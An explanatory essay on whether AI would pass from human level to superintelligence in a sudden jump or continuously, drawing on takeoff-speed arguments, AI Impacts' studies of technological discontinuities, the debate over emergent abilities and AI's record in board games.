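# From Human-Level AI to Superintelligence: A Threshold or a Continuum?

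## Human-level AI, superintelligence and the dispute over the step between them

Human-level AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), is AI about as capable as the median person on most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence (ASI) is AI that outperforms large, well-organised groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. Researchers disagree about how AI would cross the very wide gap between them. Some expect a single sharp step soon after AI reaches human level. Others expect continuous progress, possibly fast, with no distinct threshold. The answer affects how much warning people would have and whether experience with human-level systems would still be a good guide to much stronger ones.

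### The two end points

Both definitions follow *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report by researchers at Google DeepMind on what might come after human-level AI. The report sets a modest bar for AGI, which only has to match the median person on most cognitive tasks. Current models already beat people at many tasks but fail at others, so the researchers expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks from the start. They think today's models lack generality.

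The standard for ASI is far higher. AlphaGo, which beat the best human players of the board game Go, does not qualify because it is superhuman in only one domain. Genewein and colleagues compare an ASI with a well-coordinated group of tens of thousands of experts who spend ten years on a single problem using 2010 technology. An ASI reliably outperforms such a group and takes perhaps a tenth of the time. Ten thousand people working for ten years put in 100,000 person-years, so an ASI has to outperform at least roughly that much expert work on virtually every task.

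Genewein and colleagues compare ASI with groups because an AI system need not be an individual. Anyone who holds a trained model can run many copies of it at once, and one ASI might consist of millions of copies. A comparison with one human would then depend on whether those copies count as one system or many. Setting the bar at whole organisations makes that question unimportant. It also allows for a route to ASI on which no single copy is a genius. Genewein and colleagues find it hard to deny that millions of human-level copies, each running far faster than a person, would amount to superintelligence.

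The 2010 cutoff on tools keeps the human standard fixed, since people become more capable as their tools improve. With no limit on tools, a group of experts could build an ASI and give it the task, so no AI could ever outperform humanity.

A system that matched human experts across the board, without surpassing them, would be well past AGI and well short of ASI. Genewein and colleagues do not divide the range between AGI and ASI further, because they think of intelligence as a continuum. They use the Legg-Hutter score, a theoretical measure that averages a system's performance over all computable tasks and gives simpler tasks more weight. Nobody can compute the score, but on such a scale AGI and ASI are regions with no natural boundaries. Progress along a continuous scale need not be gradual, and AI could still cross it in one jump.

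### The claims of September 2026

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released a model called GPT-6 Astra. Its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, left users to judge whether Astra met the definition, and closed the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). He was vaguer before the launch, saying in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* that the model that crosses most people's threshold might be Astra, the one before it or the one after it.

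Three days after the launch, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X that AGI had arrived. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, counted two earlier declarations by Huang. In March, Huang had defined AGI as the ability to create a billion-dollar company. His September post did not mention that test, and nobody had yet shown that Astra could pass it. Nvidia had supplied the chips that OpenAI used to train Astra, and the AI critic Gary Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to make the announcement.

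Others rejected the claim, though not for the same reason. Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, had drawn up ten tasks for an AI, including writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay and mastering a new video game within hours. They would take success on eight as strong evidence of generality. The economist Basil Halperin told Roytburg that AGI had plainly not arrived by that sort of standard. In Halperin's own, simpler test, an older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6, moved a collection of playlists from iTunes to Spotify, but only after three hours of supervision.

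Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, that there must be trivial things an eight-year-old can do that Astra cannot. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney objected to definitions of AGI. OpenAI's charter describes AGI as autonomous systems that outperform humans "at most economically valuable work", and Johnson pointed out that wages, regulation and institutions determine what counts as economically valuable. OpenAI has also used the phrase "generally smarter than humans", which doesn't specify which humans or what the systems are smarter at.

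Benchmarks did not settle the matter. Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which a system must work out the rules of unfamiliar environments without instructions. It scored 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between requests. The foundation that runs the test said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) observed that neither Huang nor Brockman had given a definition or a test, and that no generally accepted test exists.

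Most of these standards are stricter than the median-human definition requires. The median adult cannot write an Oscar-calibre screenplay or found a billion-dollar company, and an AI that fails at something trivial could still match the median person on most tasks. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* sided with Huang on roughly these grounds, and complained that several of Marcus's ten requirements look more like superintelligence. But the median definition is incomplete too, since "most cognitive tasks" means little until somebody lists the tasks. Anyone who says how long AI will take to get from AGI to ASI therefore has to say what date they are counting from, because a person who counts from September 2026 will give a different figure from a person who is still waiting for AGI.

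OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" and said that people at the company talk more about a "continuous ramp of superintelligence".

### Where the idea of a step comes from

The argument for a sudden rise goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses every human in all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design better machines than people can. Good called the outcome an "intelligence explosion", and he thought it more likely than not that someone would build the machine in the twentieth century.

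Good's argument starts from a machine far more intelligent than the cleverest person, so it gives no reason to expect anything special when AI reaches the level of the median person. It implies that machines would keep improving, but not how fast, because its premises do not fix how much better each new machine is or how long it takes to build.

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge argued in *Technological Singularity* (1993) that greater-than-human intelligence would drive progress much faster and would create still more intelligent entities on ever shorter time scales. He expected the change to come faster than any earlier technical revolution, perhaps surprising the researchers who set it off, and extrapolated from progress in computer hardware to a date between 2005 and 2030. He added that if nobody managed to automate design work, hardware performance would level off and the runaway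 progress would never begin.

Vinge also distinguished "weak superhumanity", a human-equivalent mind running very fast, from "strong superhumanity", a mind better in kind than a human one. He suggested that a dog's mind running at very high speed might never arrive at a human insight.

The philosopher David Chalmers turned the argument into explicit premises. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, used three levels. AI is at least as intelligent as an average human. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++ is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs in three steps:

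1. There will be AI, before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

Each step applies only if no disaster, loss of interest or deliberate prevention gets in the way. Chalmers defined "soon after" as within decades, a cautious figure, though he thought years would not be unreasonable. The main advantage of laying out the argument in steps is that a sceptic can accept one and deny another. The whole argument assumes that intelligence can be measured and compared between systems, which Chalmers acknowledged a critic might question.

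Chalmers's AI is close to AGI, but AI++ differs from ASI because Chalmers compared it with the best individual, not with a group. Chalmers also declined to count extra speed as extra intelligence. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom took a broader view and described three forms. A speed superintelligence does everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds whose joint performance far exceeds that of any existing organisation. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter.

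These differences affect how a given system is classified. For example, a human-level system that runs a thousand times faster than a person would do a year's thinking in under nine hours. Bostrom would call it a speed superintelligence, and Vinge would call it weakly superhuman. Chalmers would consider it no more intelligent than it was at normal speed. It meets the definition of ASI in *From AGI to ASI* only if it also beats the tens of thousands of experts.

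### Effective compute and three kinds of growth

Arguments about the pace of AI often use a quantity called effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. If a new algorithm reaches the same performance with a third of the computation, it has the same effect as tripling the number of chips.

Genewein and colleagues get their estimate by multiplying three yearly factors. Hardware improvements increase the computing power a dollar buys by a factor of about 1.5, investment in hardware grows by a factor of about 2.5, and algorithms become about 3 times as efficient. The product is 11.25, which they round down to 10. The algorithmic factor is the least settled, and they also cite an estimate of 6, which would double the total to 22.5.

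If effective compute grew tenfold each year, it would be ten billion times larger after ten years. For every copy of a model that runs today, the world could then run ten billion, which is more than the number of people alive. Even with no growth in investment, they calculate that the computing cost of the same AI work would fall at least fourfold each year. At that minimum rate, work that costs $1 billion now would cost about $250,000 in six years and a little under $1,000 in ten.

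Effective compute is an input, however, and does not measure how capable the resulting systems are. If each equal gain in capability needs ten times as much effective compute as the one before, tenfold growth in effective compute every year produces linear progress. If capability rises in proportion to effective compute, the same growth produces exponential progress. Progress could be faster still if better AI speeds up AI research, a loop known as recursive self-improvement.

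That last possibility involves hyperbolic growth. Linear growth adds the same amount each year, and exponential growth adds the same percentage. Under hyperbolic growth, the percentage itself rises as the quantity rises. Chalmers quotes a 1996 illustration by Eliezer Yudkowsky in which AI systems design their own processors. The processors' speed doubles after two years, again after one more year, again after six months, and so on. Those intervals add up to four years, so the speed passes every finite value before year four. The table compares that series with linear and exponential growth, all starting at 1.

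| Years from the start | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3.5 | 3.75 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (adds 0.5 a year) | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 2.75 | 2.88 | 3 |
| Exponential (doubles every two years) | 1 | 1.41 | 2 | 2.83 | 3.36 | 3.67 | 4 |
| Hyperbolic (each doubling takes half as long as the last) | 1 | 1.33 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | no finite value |

The hyperbolic row follows the formula 4/(4 − *t*), where *t* is the time in years. Its growth rate is a quarter of its level, so it grows at 25% a year at the start, 50% when the level is 2, and 100% when the level is 4. All three rows reach 2 after two years, and the hyperbolic row is the lowest at year one. An observer could not tell from two years of rough measurements which kind of growth was under way.

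No physical quantity becomes infinite, and Chalmers noted that the laws of physics would stop such a series. Genewein and colleagues add that in finite systems friction usually slows growth long before that point and bends the curve into an S. Nobody knows where the curve would bend for AI. Hyperbolic growth is also smooth, without a jump, though its final months might well feel like a step to people living through them.

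### Who expects what

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), are the best-known proponents of a sharp step. An earlier paper by Yudkowsky describes an intelligence explosion as reinvestment, in which a mind uses its cognitive work to get better at cognitive work. Part of the case comes from human evolution, in which fairly modest changes to our ancestors' brains seem to have enormously increased what they could do.

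Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, expects progress to be continuous but fast. He argued in the 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds* that before anyone builds an AI with an explosive effect on the world, someone will have built a slightly weaker one that already has a large effect. Economic growth could still become faster than at any time in history.

Genewein and colleagues think, with low confidence, that AI will more likely either stall before AGI or pass "relatively smoothly" from AGI to a weak form of ASI. The exception is recursive self-improvement, which they cannot rule out and which could make the passage rapid. They consider a halt at exactly human level implausible because several separate obstacles would all have to be insurmountable.

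In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect no discontinuity. They see AI as a technology like electricity or the internet, which brought great change, but only as fast as people and organisations could put them to use.

The four camps are not all forecasting the same thing. Yudkowsky and Soares focus mainly on what AI systems can do, while Narayanan and Kapoor focus mainly on what happens once people try to use them. Christiano's argument relies on AI's effect on economic output. AI ability could jump suddenly in a laboratory while the economy changed only gradually, and both Yudkowsky and Narayanan could then claim to have been right.

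## Stating which kind of threshold is claimed

Nobody can check a forecast about a threshold until the forecaster says which kind they mean. Writers on AI use the word for at least five different things, and evidence against one is often irrelevant to the others.

| Kind of threshold | What it asserts | What would show it false |
|---|---|---|
| Capability jump | A gain arrives at once that would have taken many years at the earlier rate | New systems land close to where the earlier trend put them |
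| Change of rate | Capability grows at a lastingly different speed after some date | The speed after that date matches the speed before it, or soon returns to it |
| Feedback threshold | An improvement in AI brings about further improvements faster than research gets harder | With staff and chips held constant, each round of AI-assisted gains is smaller than the last |
| Abrupt effect | A smooth gain in capability produces a sudden change in the world | The effect grows in step with the capability, or the capability jumped too |
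| Line drawn by definition | A system meets a stated standard, such as the median person on most cognitive tasks | The system fails the standard |

These versions still leave details unspecified. Someone who predicts a capability jump at human level has to name a measure of capability, the size of the jump and the period in which to expect it. Otherwise, a surprising result on any benchmark could be counted as confirmation.

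A threshold set by definition does not affect the pace of progress. A person legally becomes an adult at 18 but does not grow any faster on that birthday. Similarly, a system can cross the threshold into AGI whether progress on either side of it is slow, fast or uneven.

### Thresholds on a continuous curve

Only a capability jump requires a break in the capability curve. Suppose a score rises by 2 points a year for five years and by 6 points a year after that. Progress triples in speed, but the score never skips a value. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, counts a jump in either capability or the rate of progress as a discontinuity. Other writers use the word only for a jump in capability, so two people can agree on these scores and still disagree about whether the progress is discontinuous.

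A feedback threshold may be even harder to see. Each gain along the hyperbolic curve described earlier helps produce the next, but no date on the curve stands out.

Early aviation is an example of an abrupt effect. Grace (2020) recounts in *Discontinuous progress in history* that the Wright brothers' first aeroplane had a top speed of about 30 mph, roughly the record average speed of an ocean liner in 1909. Aeroplanes became faster each year, but none could fly the roughly 1,600 miles needed to cross the Atlantic nonstop. The first to do so, in 1919, crossed about four times as fast as the fastest liner. Aeroplane speed had risen gradually for years, but the transatlantic speed record jumped as soon as aeroplanes had enough range. Grace thinks an observer could have predicted a similar leap in 1957, when the first intercontinental missile flew, by watching the trend in rocket speed overtake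 the trend in aircraft speed.

### Measuring a jump in years

The research group AI Impacts measures a jump by how many years of progress at the earlier rate it equals. If a score has been rising by 2 points a year and a new system adds 12 points at once, the jump is six years. If time has passed since the last measurement, the group subtracts that time. In its own example, a trend that had been rising by 2 units a year goes from 600 to 800 in five years, which is 100 years of progress in five, or a 95-year jump.

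The measure is easy to understand, but its result depends on how often someone measures. On the chart where progress speeds up from 2 to 6 points a year, an observer who checks at year five and next at year ten finds a gain of 30 points. At the old rate, that is 15 years of progress in five, so the observer records a ten-year jump even though only the rate changed. With yearly measurements, the first one after the change would show a jump of only two years.

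AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group last updated substantially in 2020, applied the measure to 38 trends in about 21 areas of technology, from bridge spans to explosives. Of these trends, 20 had at least one jump of more than ten years, and 15 had at least one of more than a hundred. The researchers counted 88 jumps in all, caused by 63 separate events. Many were departures from trends too short or noisy to extrapolate with confidence. Only ten events produced a jump of over a century from a clear earlier trend:

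- the Pyramid of Djoser
- the steamship Great Eastern
- the first and second transatlantic telegraph cables
- the first non-stop transatlantic flight
- the George Washington Bridge
- the Paris Gun, a German weapon of the First World War
- nuclear weapons
- the first intercontinental ballistic missile
- a superconductor that worked at over 90 kelvin

The researchers chose trends they thought were likely to contain jumps, so these counts give a rough upper limit for technology in general. Two of the trends concerned AI: the rating of the best chess program from 1984 to 2018, and error rates in the ImageNet image-recognition contest. Neither had a jump of more than ten years.

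The survey's implications for AI depend on which average one uses. Large, clear jumps occurred at a rate of about 0.1% per trend per year, which would give a 1% chance of one in any particular decade. But they accounted for 14% of all the progress in the trends. The yearly rate is low partly because some trends include thousands of years without such a jump. The 14% figure is a more relevant starting point for estimating whether AI will go from AGI to ASI in one jump, though the choice of trends probably makes it too high.

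Whether something counts as a jump can also depend on what people expected and what they measured. The Great Eastern was about 400 years ahead of its time if ship sizes had been growing linearly or exponentially. Grace found that a hyperbola fitted the sizes of British warships better, and on that curve the ship was only 11 to 13 years early. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in explosive power per unit of weight, but they were not clearly an advance in explosive power per dollar.

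Grace also found a fairly sharp change in the rate of progress in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. Land speed records had no jump of more than ten years when the researchers treated them as a single linear trend, even though the rate of progress rose from 1.8 to 164 mph a year around the arrival of jet-propelled cars. Grace called the link between rate changes and jumps a quick observation that needed checking. If the link is real, a jump in AI would be a reason to expect faster progress afterwards.

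AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* reports that the group had seen no convincing argument that a large jump is more likely in AI than in other technologies. The group still regarded the question as open.

### Christiano's definition of slow takeoff

Writers on this subject call the transition to overwhelmingly powerful AI a "takeoff". In *Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano counts a takeoff as slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

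This is still very fast. World output grows at around 3% a year and takes more than twenty years to double, whereas doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year. AI Impacts searched the historical record for exceptions to the pattern in which output doubles over some period only after doubling over a period four times as long, and found them only before 3000 BC. Christiano's slow takeoff would therefore continue this pattern, but at a speed nobody has experienced.

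The essay *A slow takeoff might still look fast* gives a simple model in which AI can do any work that people do, so world output is human output plus AI output, and AI output triples every year. The table applies this model with human output fixed at 100.

| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI output | 1.2 | 3.7 | 11.1 | 33.3 | 100 | 300 |
| World output | 101.2 | 103.7 | 111.1 | 133.3 | 200 | 400 |
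| Growth over the year | – | 2.4% | 7.1% | 20% | 50% | 100% |

The first one-year doubling of world output comes between years four and five. Over the four years before that, output almost doubles, and growth of even 1% a year in human output would complete the doubling. The takeoff is slow by Christiano's test. But AI's share of world output rises from a tenth at year two to three quarters at year five.

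If AI output grew tenfold each year instead, the first one-year doubling would begin when AI output was an eighth of human output. World output would have risen by about 12% in the preceding four years, so the takeoff would count as fast. Because AI output follows a smooth exponential curve in both cases, a fast takeoff by this test is not evidence of a capability jump.

Inconsistent vocabulary adds to the confusion. Bostrom used "slow takeoff" for a transition lasting decades or centuries and would have called one that took a few years "moderate". *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* objects that people say "slow" when they mean smooth, and argues that a smooth takeoff might well be over sooner. The slides *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* use separate terms for how fast AI improves and how fast its impact on the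 world grows. Christiano's test covers only the impact that appears in economic output.

### A task with twenty steps

The way a test is scored can also make a gradual improvement look sudden. Suppose a task has 20 steps and one mistake ruins it. If an AI gets each step right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it completes the task with probability *p*²⁰. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) calculate that such an AI completes a task of ln(0.5)/ln(*p*) steps half the time.

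| Reliability per step | Success on 20 steps | Steps completed half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 12% | 7 |
| 0.95 | 36% | 14 |
| 0.99 | 82% | 69 |
| 0.999 | 98% | 693 |

Between the first row and the third, reliability per step rises by 9 percentage points and success on the whole task by 70. Testing single steps would show a modest improvement, while testing whole tasks would show that an AI that nearly always failed now usually succeeds. Both results are correct, but neither shows a capability jump, because the table does not include dates. If reliability rose slowly from 0.90 to 0.99 over several years, the change was gradual in every column.

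The formula relies on assumptions that Sinha and colleagues found false in practice. They gave language models a dictionary of words and numbers and asked them to keep a running total as words came in. Accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on, partly because models made more mistakes when they could see their earlier ones. Models that reasoned at length before answering did not have this problem. Real systems can also notice and correct an error, which the formula does not account for.

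### The dispute over emergent abilities

The same arithmetic is central to a long argument about language models. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. The paper collected dozens of examples in which performance stayed close to chance as models grew and then rose sharply. On a set of arithmetic problems that included three-digit addition, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² operations. Google's LaMDA models needed about five times as much. Wei and colleagues argued that nobody could predict such abilities by extrapolating from small models, because small models did not show them.

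Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that the sharpness came from the scoring. If a model's chance of getting each token (a word or part of a word) right improves smoothly with size, its chance of getting a five-token answer exactly right is roughly that chance to the power of five, which stays near zero for a long time and then climbs steeply. When they rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by counting how many tokens were wrong, the sudden rise became a steady one. They also made the test larger, since a short test will usually record a success rate of one in a thousand as zero. On the larger test, even the smallest models did better than chance.

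Wei and colleagues had already warned that all-or-nothing scoring can hide gradual gains, but they thought this an incomplete explanation of emergence because abilities also emerged on multiple-choice questions, which have no partly correct answers. Schaeffer and colleagues answered that multiple-choice scoring is also abrupt, since a model gets no credit until it gives the right option the highest probability. When they scored the probability that LaMDA gave to the right option, the jumps disappeared there as well. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two scoring rules, exact match and multiple choice.

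Later work found cases that this explanation does not cover. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) reports that Du and colleagues compared models by pre-training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. They found that some abilities appeared only once the loss fell below a certain level, and that this tipping point remained under continuous scoring. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) offers a third explanation. On some tasks, networks of the same size that differ only in their random starting point either succeed or fail, with little in between. The proportion that succeed rises gradually with size, but a researcher who trains only one network of each size sees a sudden change.

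*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported cases but not all. One of the clearest exceptions is how much a model benefits from a long passage of earlier text. Researchers measured this with a continuous metric, comparing the model's errors late in a passage with its errors near the start. The benefit changed abruptly during training, while the model's overall loss showed only a small bump. One theory is that models acquire many small skills, each suddenly but at different times, so overall performance improves smoothly.

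Prediction has improved too. According to *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026), continuous measures make results on several standard benchmarks more than 80% predictable from experiments that use 0.01% of the final model's compute. Barez and colleagues describe another method, in which researchers fine-tune small models on a task and use the results to estimate whether models trained with up to four times as much compute will have the ability. They add that nearly all the evidence for early warning signs inside models is retrospective, because researchers knew which change they were looking for.

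By 2026, neither side's original position had held up in full. Many emergent abilities were artefacts of the metric, but some sharp transitions in particular skills or mechanisms are real. These occur along a scale of model size or training rather than over calendar time. For example, Google's PaLM model first beat chance on a word-meaning test somewhere between two versions whose training compute differed about eightfold. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, that gap represents about eleven months. The AI Impacts measure cannot give the size of the jump in the test score, because the earlier trend was flat and any gain would equal an infinite number of years of progress at the earlier rate.

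### Evidence for a different threshold

The most common error in this debate is to treat evidence for one kind of threshold as proof of another, as often happens with emergent abilities. Even a real, sudden gain on one task does not show that general capability will jump, because general capability can rise smoothly while individual abilities appear suddenly. The word "emergent" adds to the confusion because, as *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) points out, some studies apply it to any ability the model was not explicitly trained for, however gradually that ability arrived. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends that before claiming a sharp transition, researchers use a continuous score where they can, vary the prompts, remove worked examples from them, and look for changes inside the model that precede the visible one.

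Sceptics make the same error in reverse when they cite a smooth benchmark chart against recursive self-improvement. The chart is evidence against a capability jump during the period it covers, but it does not rule out a feedback threshold, because self-amplifying growth can look just as smooth.

People also misread sudden effects. If a profession automated most of its work within a year, many would conclude that AI had suddenly become much more capable, but the cause could be a small gain in reliability that made long tasks worth delegating. Observers would need a record of AI's reliability in the preceding years to tell which had happened.

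When people announce that AGI has arrived, they are referring to a threshold set by definition. If Brockman and Huang were right in September 2026, some system had met a standard for AGI, but that would not show that progress had jumped or sped up, or was about to.

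## Checking whether human level is a special point

AI progress would change at human level only if something about that level affected how researchers build AI or how well AI can perform. The best-known general measure of machine intelligence does not define a human level. But current training methods rely on people for data, concepts and much of the grading, and any of these could slow progress once AI is about as good as the people it relies on.

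### A scale without people

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) begins by defining intelligence informally as a measure of an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent here is anything that acts, including a person pressing keys. In each round, the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, and the agent responds with an action. In one example, the agent guesses how many heads will come up when two coins land, and wins a dollar if it is right. Almost any game, puzzle or test fits this format.

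The Legg-Hutter score adds up the agent's rewards over all such environments:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π), summed over every environment μ in E

- π is the agent, a rule that turns everything it has seen so far into its next action.
- μ is one environment, including the goal that its rewards imply.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
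- V(μ, π) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with each extra bit.
- Υ (upsilon) is the agent's score.

The table applies the formula to a toy world with only three environments.

| Environment | Complexity in bits | Weight | Specialist's reward | Generalist's reward |
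|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1/8 | 0 | 0.6 |
| B | 5 | 1/32 | 0 | 0.4 |
| C | 10 | 1/1,024 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Score | | | 0.001 | 0.088 |

The specialist is perfect in the most complex environment and useless elsewhere, so the mediocre generalist scores about 90 times as high. For the same reason, Legg and Hutter rank IBM's chess computer Deep Blue below a very simple learning program.

Legg and Hutter's formula does not refer to people. The only point that stands out on its scale is the maximum, the score of a theoretical agent called AIXI that no computer could run. Legg and Hutter did not know where a human would score. They thought people should do well in very simple environments, but much of the brain specialises in processing information from the human senses. They wondered whether some learning algorithms might compare well with humans.

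The score has serious limits. No program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every environment, so nobody can compute the score exactly. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, acknowledged that building a practical test from it "is not straightforward". Legg and Hutter justify the weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data, but *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects that justification. An environment's complexity also depends somewhat on the programming language used to describe it. Theorists usually ignore this because switching languages adds at most a fixed number of bits, but 20 extra bits would cut an environment's weight by a factor of about a million.

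The formula therefore supports only the conclusion that a general scale of intelligence need not have a special point at human level. It gives no information about how fast AI moves along the scale.

### How long AI took to cross the human range

If reaching human level made further progress harder or easier, AI would improve at different speeds below and above it. Games provide the longest records. The table draws on *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (AI Impacts), *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (AI Impacts, 2020) and *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020).

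| Game | AI at beginner level | AI at or above the best human | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkers | about 1956 | 1994 | about 38 |
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | about 49 |
| Go | before 1987 | 2017 | more than 30 |

Chess allows the best comparison because players have Elo ratings, based on their results against other rated players. A beginner is rated about 800, and the highest rating any human has reached is 2882. One estimate puts a 1957 program at about 800. Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but AI Impacts dates superhuman chess to 2006, when the program Rybka reached 2902. By July 2020 the best program was rated 3558.

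By these figures, ratings rose about 43 points a year up to the level of the best human and about 47 a year afterwards. Averages over such long periods could hide faster and slower spells, the 1957 rating has no clear source, and computer ratings come from a separate list. Still, the figures show no sign that progress stopped or jumped at human level.

Progress in checkers did eventually reach a ceiling, but the limit came from the game itself. The program Chinook won the world title in 1994 when the champion, Marion Tinsley, withdrew because of illness after six draws. In 2007 researchers worked out how either side can guarantee a draw from the opening position, which is the best possible result against a perfect opponent. AI Impacts warns that its checkers dates are somewhat unreliable.

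Progress in Go looks more sudden towards the end. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) points out that Go programs took six months to go from never having beaten a professional to beating one of the world's best players, though they had spent decades before that climbing through the amateur ranks.

Records are less complete outside board games. According to AI Impacts, AI took about twenty years to go from beginner to high professional level at the video game StarCraft, but only three to go from matching an untrained person to matching a trained one at classifying ImageNet pictures. IBM's Watson took two or three years to go from matching weaker champions of the quiz show Jeopardy! to beating the best. For some tasks, nobody can measure how long AI took to cross the human range because, as *AI Performance on Human Tasks* notes, researchers tested their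 programs only against experts.

### The argument that the human range is short

Yudkowsky and Bostrom expected AI to cross the human range quickly. In a well-known chart associated with both of them, a mouse and a chimpanzee are far apart on a line, while the "village idiot" and Einstein are almost at the same point. They reasoned that human brains are nearly identical to one another when compared with the brains of other animals, and that the difference between a dull person and a genius seems large only because we spend our lives among people. If the engineering effort needed to cross the range is equally small, AI would go from dull to brilliant very fast.

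AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* argues that human intelligence spans a wide range, at least compared with everything below it. In a 1957 study, the most productive researchers in a laboratory often produced at least ten times as much as the least productive. In one year's Putnam mathematics competition, a third of the entrants scored zero and at least one scored 100. *How broad is the human cognitive spectrum* adds that in many fields the median practitioner is surprisingly close to the unskilled end.

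None of this shows how hard it is to improve an AI. Harmful mutations enter the human genome in every generation, so people would differ in ability no matter how hard intelligence was to design. AI Impacts compares this to breaking a random part of a machine. The machine gets worse, but that doesn't mean it was easy to design or that adding a random part would make it better.

The crossing times are better evidence, and they count against a very fast crossing. Yudkowsky has since agreed that he underestimated the distance between his two human figures. He also pointed out that the stretch took less than 7% of AI's 75-year history, or about five years. The decades AI took to cross the human range in board games may be a poor guide to general systems, and any crossing could be much faster if AI did the research itself.

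Neither view makes human level a special point. If the range of human ability is short, AI improving at a constant rate would pass through it quickly, and people would see a leap even though progress had not sped up. If the range is long, AI would spend years somewhere between an ordinary person and the best expert.

### Training data made by people

Language models learn mostly from human writing, and developers are using it up faster than people produce it. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that high-quality text will run out later this decade. Images, audio and video would last longer, but people cannot produce those fast enough either. Training a model repeatedly on its own unfiltered output does not solve the shortage, since there is evidence that the model stops improving or gets worse.

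A shortage of text would by itself stop progress wherever AI was when the text ran out, which might be well below or well above human level. The quality of the text is a more specific reason to expect progress to become difficult near human level. The internet contains far more ordinary writing than work by the best experts, so a model that learns by imitation could reach an ordinary standard quickly but then be hard to improve further.

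The reply is that AI can generate data better than its own unaided work. DeepMind's AlphaZero did this for chess and Go. Its neural network suggested promising moves, and a search looked ahead from those suggestions to choose a better move than the network would have chosen alone. The network then learned to predict the search's choices, which made the next search stronger. In October 2017 DeepMind announced a version of AlphaGo that had learned only by playing itself, so the supply of human games did not limit its training. It won 89 of 100 games against the version that had beaten the world's top-ranked player that May.

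Developers can apply the same method to language models by letting a model spend more computation on each answer, keeping the best answers and training the next model on them. They can also get training data from simulated environments. A large share of training already consists of artificial tasks on which a model learns from rewards (reinforcement learning). Genewein and colleagues expect the data shortage to do no more than slow progress if developers can keep producing such data as they add computing power. But the method requires someone or something that can tell which of a language model's answers are better, whereas in Go the rules decide who won.

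### Human concepts

Alexander Lerchner, one of the researchers behind *From AGI to ASI*, has proposed that training on human work could limit AI to human ideas, a limit he calls the "abstraction barrier". He argues that computation alone cannot discover fundamentally new concepts, because discovering them requires an agent that experiences the world and can connect physical reality to symbols. Current models get concepts such as force and causality ready-made from human text. They can combine these in new ways, and their speed and memory can make the results superhuman, but they might never add a basic concept of their own.

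To illustrate the idea, Genewein and colleagues imagine training a modern model on as much text as today's models get, but with only the scientific knowledge from before Newton. They think it highly improbable that the model could reason its way to general relativity, let alone quantum mechanics, without calculus, universal gravitation or electromagnetism.

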